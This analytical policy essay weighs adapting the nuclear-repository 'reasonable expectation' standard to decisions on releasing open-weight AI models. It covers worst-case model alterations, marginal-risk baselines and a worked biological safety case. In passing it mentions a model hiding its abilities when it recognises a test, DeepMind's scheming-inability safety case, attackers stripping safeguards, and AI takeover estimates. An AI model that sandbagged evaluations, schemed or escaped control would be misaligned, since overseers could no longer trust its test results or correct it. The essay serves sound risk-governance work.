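The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a reasonable expectation as requiring less than absolute proof because absolute proof is impossible, as it is for a released model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, February 2026, Anthropic said that even after extensive tests it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

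A law would need to say clearly that it does not demand proof, and even that may not be enough. When California's Senate Bill 1047 required "reasonable assurance", its text said that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Opponents still claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" safety, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), and this probably helped get the phrase removed. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives another reason for the change to "reasonable care", that nobody could foresee every harm. EPA faced the same difficulty with repositories, but it kept a standard about the outcome and accepted less than proof that repositories would meet it.

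But EPA was dealing with waste that already existed and had to go somewhere. A developer without enough evidence can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot undo their publication. It describes how the Chinese developer Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to its GLM-5.3 model first and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

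A regulator can therefore ask more of a release than of a repository. The impossibility of proof justifies accepting less than proof, but not accepting whatever evidence exists on the planned release date. Delaying a release achieves less if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model.

### Uncertainty about people and tools

The second characteristic allows for the greater uncertainty of long-term projections. This also fits a release, but there the uncertainty comes from people and later technology, and it grows over months instead of millennia. If altering a model to make it dangerous costs $5 million when the developer publishes it, and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $5,000 after ten years. Far more people could then afford to misuse the same weights.

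At Yucca Mountain, EPA dealt with uncertainty about people by holding society and technology constant. That is tolerable for a repository because people's habits affect the dose much more than they affect the leak. A regulator that held attackers' tools constant when assessing a released AI model would leave out much of the risk.

Every safety case needs some simplifications, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest asking whether each one is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The assumption that tools will not improve may be true enough for a six-month trial on the developer's servers, but not for a permanent release. They also find that as uncertainty grows, the evidence shifts from direct measurements of the system to structural and theoretical arguments. A case for release would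 probably need both measurements of today's altered copies and an argument about what future tools could add.

### Factors that are hard to measure

Under the third characteristic, analysts may not leave out an important factor just because they cannot measure it precisely. For a model release, they would have to consider future tools, the number and skill of attackers, and the strength of society's defences.

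Tse and Galeev's framework, which the research organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, includes most of these. It has four factors: where and how people will run the model, who might misuse it, what an altered copy could do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. The framework relies on an overall judgment rather than a formula. This reflects the limits of the evidence, but two assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

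Leaving out a factor amounts to assuming a value for it. If a developer tests only today's retraining methods, it is assuming that those methods will not improve. A critic who ignores society's defences is likewise assuming that the defences never work.

Under the NRC's exception for drilling, DOE had to assume that drilling happens instead of estimating how likely it is. A regulator could likewise assume that someone attempts a biological attack, and ask how much the model raises the chance of success. Misuse of a model is more like drilling than corrosion, because both depend on what people decide to do. But the NRC's driller hits the waste by accident, while an attacker looks for the most dangerous thing available.

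### Attackers choose the worst version

This makes the fourth characteristic the hardest to transfer. Under it, analysts focus on the full range of reasonable values instead of only the extremes. Attackers of a released model search that range for the combination that will hurt people most, which the natural processes acting on a repository don't do.

Suppose testers make 100 altered versions of a model. Ninety-nine give a novice no useful help, but one raises the novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1 to 21 per cent. The average increase across the 100 versions is 0.2 percentage points. If attackers find and share the version that works, their chance rises by 20 points, a hundred times the average. They need not be skilled. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download.

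An average over typical users is misleading for the same reason. A model that helps a million people with their homework and helps one person cause a pandemic would still have a very good average.

A regulator can still use averages for the things that attackers do not control. One way to combine the two is:

R = average over u of [ the largest H(a, u) among alterations a that cost no more than B ]

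H is the harm, a is an alteration, B is the attacker's budget, and u stands for everything nobody chooses, such as whether a laboratory procedure fails or a defence works. Suppose the best alteration adds 20 percentage points when a defence fails and nothing when it works. If the defence works half the time, R is 10 percentage points.

Without a limit on the attacker's budget, the worst case has no limit either. An attacker with enough money could train a dangerous model from scratch, and the release would make no difference. The fourth characteristic helps here because it requires the regulator to consider a defensible range of attackers, from amateurs to well-funded groups, and not just the most powerful one imaginable. For each attacker, the regulator should then assume the best alteration that attacker could make.

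Nobody can be sure of having found that alteration. Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while deliberately altering the model gives a tighter upper bound. An altered copy may well do more than any prompt could get the original to do. But a cleverer attacker could still produce worse behaviour than the testers did, so the result is a higher lower bound, not an upper bound.

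### What would take the place of dose, background and the person at the well?

The regulator would also need equivalents for the conventions that make a repository calculation possible.

| At a repository | Nearest equivalent for a release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dose to the person at the well | Extra deaths or losses per year | Depends on guesses about attackers and defences |
| Flow of radioactivity out of the rock | What the most dangerous affordable alteration can do | Nobody has an agreed scale for converting it to harm |
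| Natural background | What people could do without AI | Shifts if it includes earlier models |
| Compliance period | A fixed number of years after release | Tools can change within months |
| The reasonably maximally exposed individual | An attacker with specified skills and resources | Real attackers adapt |

**The indicator.** Developers mostly use the second row already. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, whereas other industries use explicit methods for deciding what risk is tolerable. Testers can measure capability without predicting how society will respond, which gives it the same advantage as the flow of radioactivity out of the rock. Like that flow, capability needs a reference value, but there is no good one. Developers' biological thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful"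 or "material" help, and Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous.

Extra harm is closer to what people care about. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and expert judgment to estimate the risk of a scenario without language models, then estimates the risk again with language models in use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks such as ransomware against a small company. Its second estimate assumes that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. Analysts who build these models have to state their guesses, which is better than leaving them out.

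The average number of extra deaths would depend heavily on rare pandemics. A limit like WIPP's might therefore work better, such as less than one chance in 1,000 a year that the release causes an attack killing more than 10,000 people. These figures are invented, and a legislature would have to set the real ones.

The assessment period should be long enough to include the peak risk, as the National Academy of Sciences recommended for Yucca Mountain. For hacking, the peak may come in the first weeks, before defenders have fixed the flaws the model can find. For biology, it may come years later, when laboratory work is easier. Weights last indefinitely, but people stop using old models when better ones appear. If the better models are also more dangerous, the hazard has not declined, and ending the assessment then would excuse one release because of a worse one.

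**The attacker.** Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would fix these before testing, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial, so that it could not choose a weak attacker after seeing the results. It would be better still if the regulator chose them, as the NRC, not DOE, fixed the volume of water in the well calculation. One attacker would not be enough, because a criminal gang seeking ransom money and a small group trying to start an epidemic need different kinds of help.

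### Can marginal risk play the part of natural background?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one way to judge open models. This is somewhat like radiation rules, which also limit what a source adds to the background. But the radiation limit is fixed, and earlier repositories don't count as background.

Developers are much less consistent about the baseline they compare a model with. Some use what people could do before modern AI, and others use the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that their safety policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects the second baseline for open-weight models because small increases in risk would compound.

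The second approach also fails when developers act at the same time. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its release adds no risk, because the other model will be available anyway. Together the two releases may add a great deal of risk, but neither company's marginal risk includes it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version of this problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

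Some harms grow even if the first model is no worse than its rivals. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives the example of bad health advice, which is likely to increase with the number of users. It adds that a competitor's model is difficult to evaluate from outside, so a company may misjudge that model and wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards.

*Marginal risk is BS* objects that there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's share of the risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a hundred times too high, a tenth of it is still ten times too high.

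Marginal risk can be part of the test if the regulator uses a baseline that excludes AI models, or at least stays fixed, and sets the limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports an absolute limit by pointing out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also says that a company or regulator has to set a stable level of tolerable risk before it can use marginal risk.

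A developer could still report how its model compares with the latest open ones. That comparison is relevant to whether withholding the model would protect anyone, but it does not show that the risk is acceptable.

### A safety case for an invented release

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model about as capable as the best open ones. The developer claims that, over the next five years, the release will not raise the yearly risk of a biological attack by more than the regulator's limit. It offers three lines of argument.

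**The model has limited capability.** Testers spend $5 million retraining a copy to make it as dangerous as they can. In a laboratory trial, novices who use this copy do no better than novices who use the internet.

The developer removed hazardous knowledge by filtering documents about dangerous viruses out of the training data. When testers try to put the knowledge back, the model learns it slowly and unreliably.

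**Society has defences.** Companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, so an attacker with good instructions would still struggle to get the materials.

If all three are sound and independent, this is a strong case. Even if the model is more capable than the tests suggest, it may lack the crucial facts, and even if an attacker has the facts, a DNA company may refuse the order. But the lines share several assumptions:

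- The same specialists may have decided which viruses to filter out, which to test for and which sequences to screen. A route to a weapon that they missed would defeat all three lines at once.
- The first two lines assume that the testers were about as good at retraining as a real attacker would be. They also assume that the model did not hide its abilities because it recognised a test.
- They may both assume that the attacker has only the model. Someone who gives it the missing documents gets around the filtering, and a trial in which nobody did so would not reveal this.
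- All three may assume an amateur. A government laboratory has its own experts and can make its own DNA.

If each of the three lines leaves 10 per cent doubt, multiplying them leaves 0.1 per cent. But a 3 per cent chance of a missed route that defeats all three puts the doubt above 3 per cent, however good the rest of the evidence is. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to techniques for keeping AI systems under control, and recommends prioritising those that fail for different reasons, even if each is somewhat less reliable.

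Each line of argument is also a chain of claims. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all necessary. To be 95 per cent confident in it, they would have needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, which they thought would be very hard to achieve.

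There are several ways to check the shared assumptions. The developer could ask a separate group of biologists to draw up the list for testing without seeing the list for filtering. It could give the novices in the trial the documents it had filtered out. With permission, a government could place disguised orders with DNA companies to see how many get through. Each of these checks could produce a bad result, so a good result would be some evidence that the assumptions hold.

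Unlike a repository's canisters and rock, which work without anyone's help, the DNA screening in the third line works only as long as companies keep doing it, and no test can remove that weakness. EPA did not let applicants count on guards and maintenance for more than 100 years, because institutions fail. A regulator could likewise give credit only for defences that already operate, and only for a limited time.

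An honest statement of confidence based on the evidence as first described would probably support offering the model on the developer's servers, with monitoring, while the checks went ahead. It would not yet support publishing the weights. The case also covers only biology, and the second line of argument would be much weaker for hacking.

### The case for adopting the standard

The best argument for reasonable expectation is that the alternatives are worse. A regulator that demanded proof would in effect ban every capable open model, or encourage developers to pass off test results as proof. A regulator that demanded only reasonable care might never ask whether the model was safe enough. Developers can meet a standard of reasonable expectation, and it still requires the regulator to judge whether the model is safe enough.

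The standard would also require a full record that outsiders could examine. A recent review shows how useful this can be. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six reviewed that case part-time over three months.

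The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or explained how long the case would remain valid. They judged the test results moderate evidence about the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence about what the model could do in real use. One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers.

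The model was closed, and the reviewers were not sure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything. But they did the review in about four person-months, with little help from the company. A reviewer who finds such gaps before a release can still affect the decision.

### The case against

No agency has a record on released AI models like the NRC's record on Yucca Mountain. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest, with the risk reports it receives under the EU code, but opponents have no hearing at which to question the developer's experts. Without an independent body to judge the full record, the standard requires only that the developer be satisfied with its own.

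The science of AI models is also young. Repository analysts can extrapolate from corrosion tests because chemistry limits how a metal can corrode, but Casper and colleagues report that nobody has a practical theory for predicting which abilities a model will acquire from its training data. Without such a theory, a "defensible range" is hard to define.

It also matters who chooses the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the developer already wanted to do. They criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for trying to justify a finished model, when safety engineers would expect the case to influence the design from the start. A full record is also worth less if a model wrote most of it. In their paper on understanding, Barrett and Bloomfield raise the newer worry that AI-generated documents can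 seem coherent even when nobody at the company really understands the argument.

Flexible wording could make all this worse. The NRC staff never had to decide how much doubt a reasonable expectation allows, because DOE's calculated doses were so far below the limits. AI developers have no agreed limit and no way to show such a margin. Because proof would always be impossible, commissioners could use that as a reason to approve a weak case.

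Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because capabilities are advancing quickly. A developer that cited the clean history of its weaker models would be relying on the record of a different hazard.

Most of these objections concern the rules and institutions around the standard at Yucca Mountain rather than its four characteristics. Congress and the agencies supplied a numerical limit, fixed conventions, a separate regulator and a right to a hearing. An AI regulator that copied the definition without these would have the most permissive part of the system and few of its restraints.

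### Should the benefits of openness count?

US repository rules do not let an applicant offset a high dose by pointing to the benefits of nuclear power. For AI models the benefits are harder to set aside, because some of them concern safety. Outside researchers can study an open model's internals, and defenders can adapt it to protect their own systems.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt takes this argument furthest in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He guesses that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by adding somewhat more than 0.1 per cent to the yearly chance of a pandemic. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at 30 million. An added 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic that deadly would mean 30,000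 deaths a year on average, so reaching his total requires a higher chance or some much worse pandemics.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. Open models help researchers outside the big companies work on safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He believes this reduces the risk that AI systems escape human control, a risk he considers far larger. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 30 per cent, and expected deaths, mostly from takeover, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

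On those figures, expected deaths from the larger risk are about 1.6 billion, so open models would offset a year of biological deaths if they reduced that risk by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small. Its direction is also uncertain, since Greenblatt accepts that open models could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Someone who believes in the larger risk could use this argument to justify almost any release, but it gives no justification to someone who doesn't believe in that risk.

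A regulator should therefore count safety benefits but keep them separate from the finding on risk. It would first state how much harm it expects. An elected body, or someone else without a stake in the release, could then decide whether the benefits justify that harm. Greenblatt's position is close to this. He does not campaign for such releases, and says that a company would be acting aggressively if it made one without a decision by an impartial and legitimate third party. He also notes that the benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

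### When the test should be stricter

Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He also expects the biological risk to rise sharply once models can speed up the development of new weapons instead of helping amateurs with known ones.

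Tse and colleagues would suspend a release if the model crossed a "red line" in an area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that openness worsens it. That lack of evidence is a weak reason to leave the risk out of a decision nobody can reverse. The omission is also hard to reconcile with the third characteristic, under which an important factor stays in the analysis even if the evidence about it is poor.

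The size of the possible harm is a good reason for a stricter test. If regulators wrongly judge Yucca Mountain safe, people near one valley may receive a higher radiation dose than the law allows, whereas the same mistake about a model that can help start a pandemic may lead to millions of deaths. A 1 per cent chance of 30 million deaths is 300,000 expected deaths, so confidence that would be excellent for a repository could be far too low for such a model.

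A principle of British safety law, described by Feakins and colleagues, could make the test stricter. It requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that an owner must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For an AI model, keeping the weights on the developer's servers is nearly always practicable. A low calculated risk alone would therefore not be enough to justify releasing a very dangerous model. The developer would also have to show that the benefits lost by keeping it closed were grossly disproportionate to the harm avoided.
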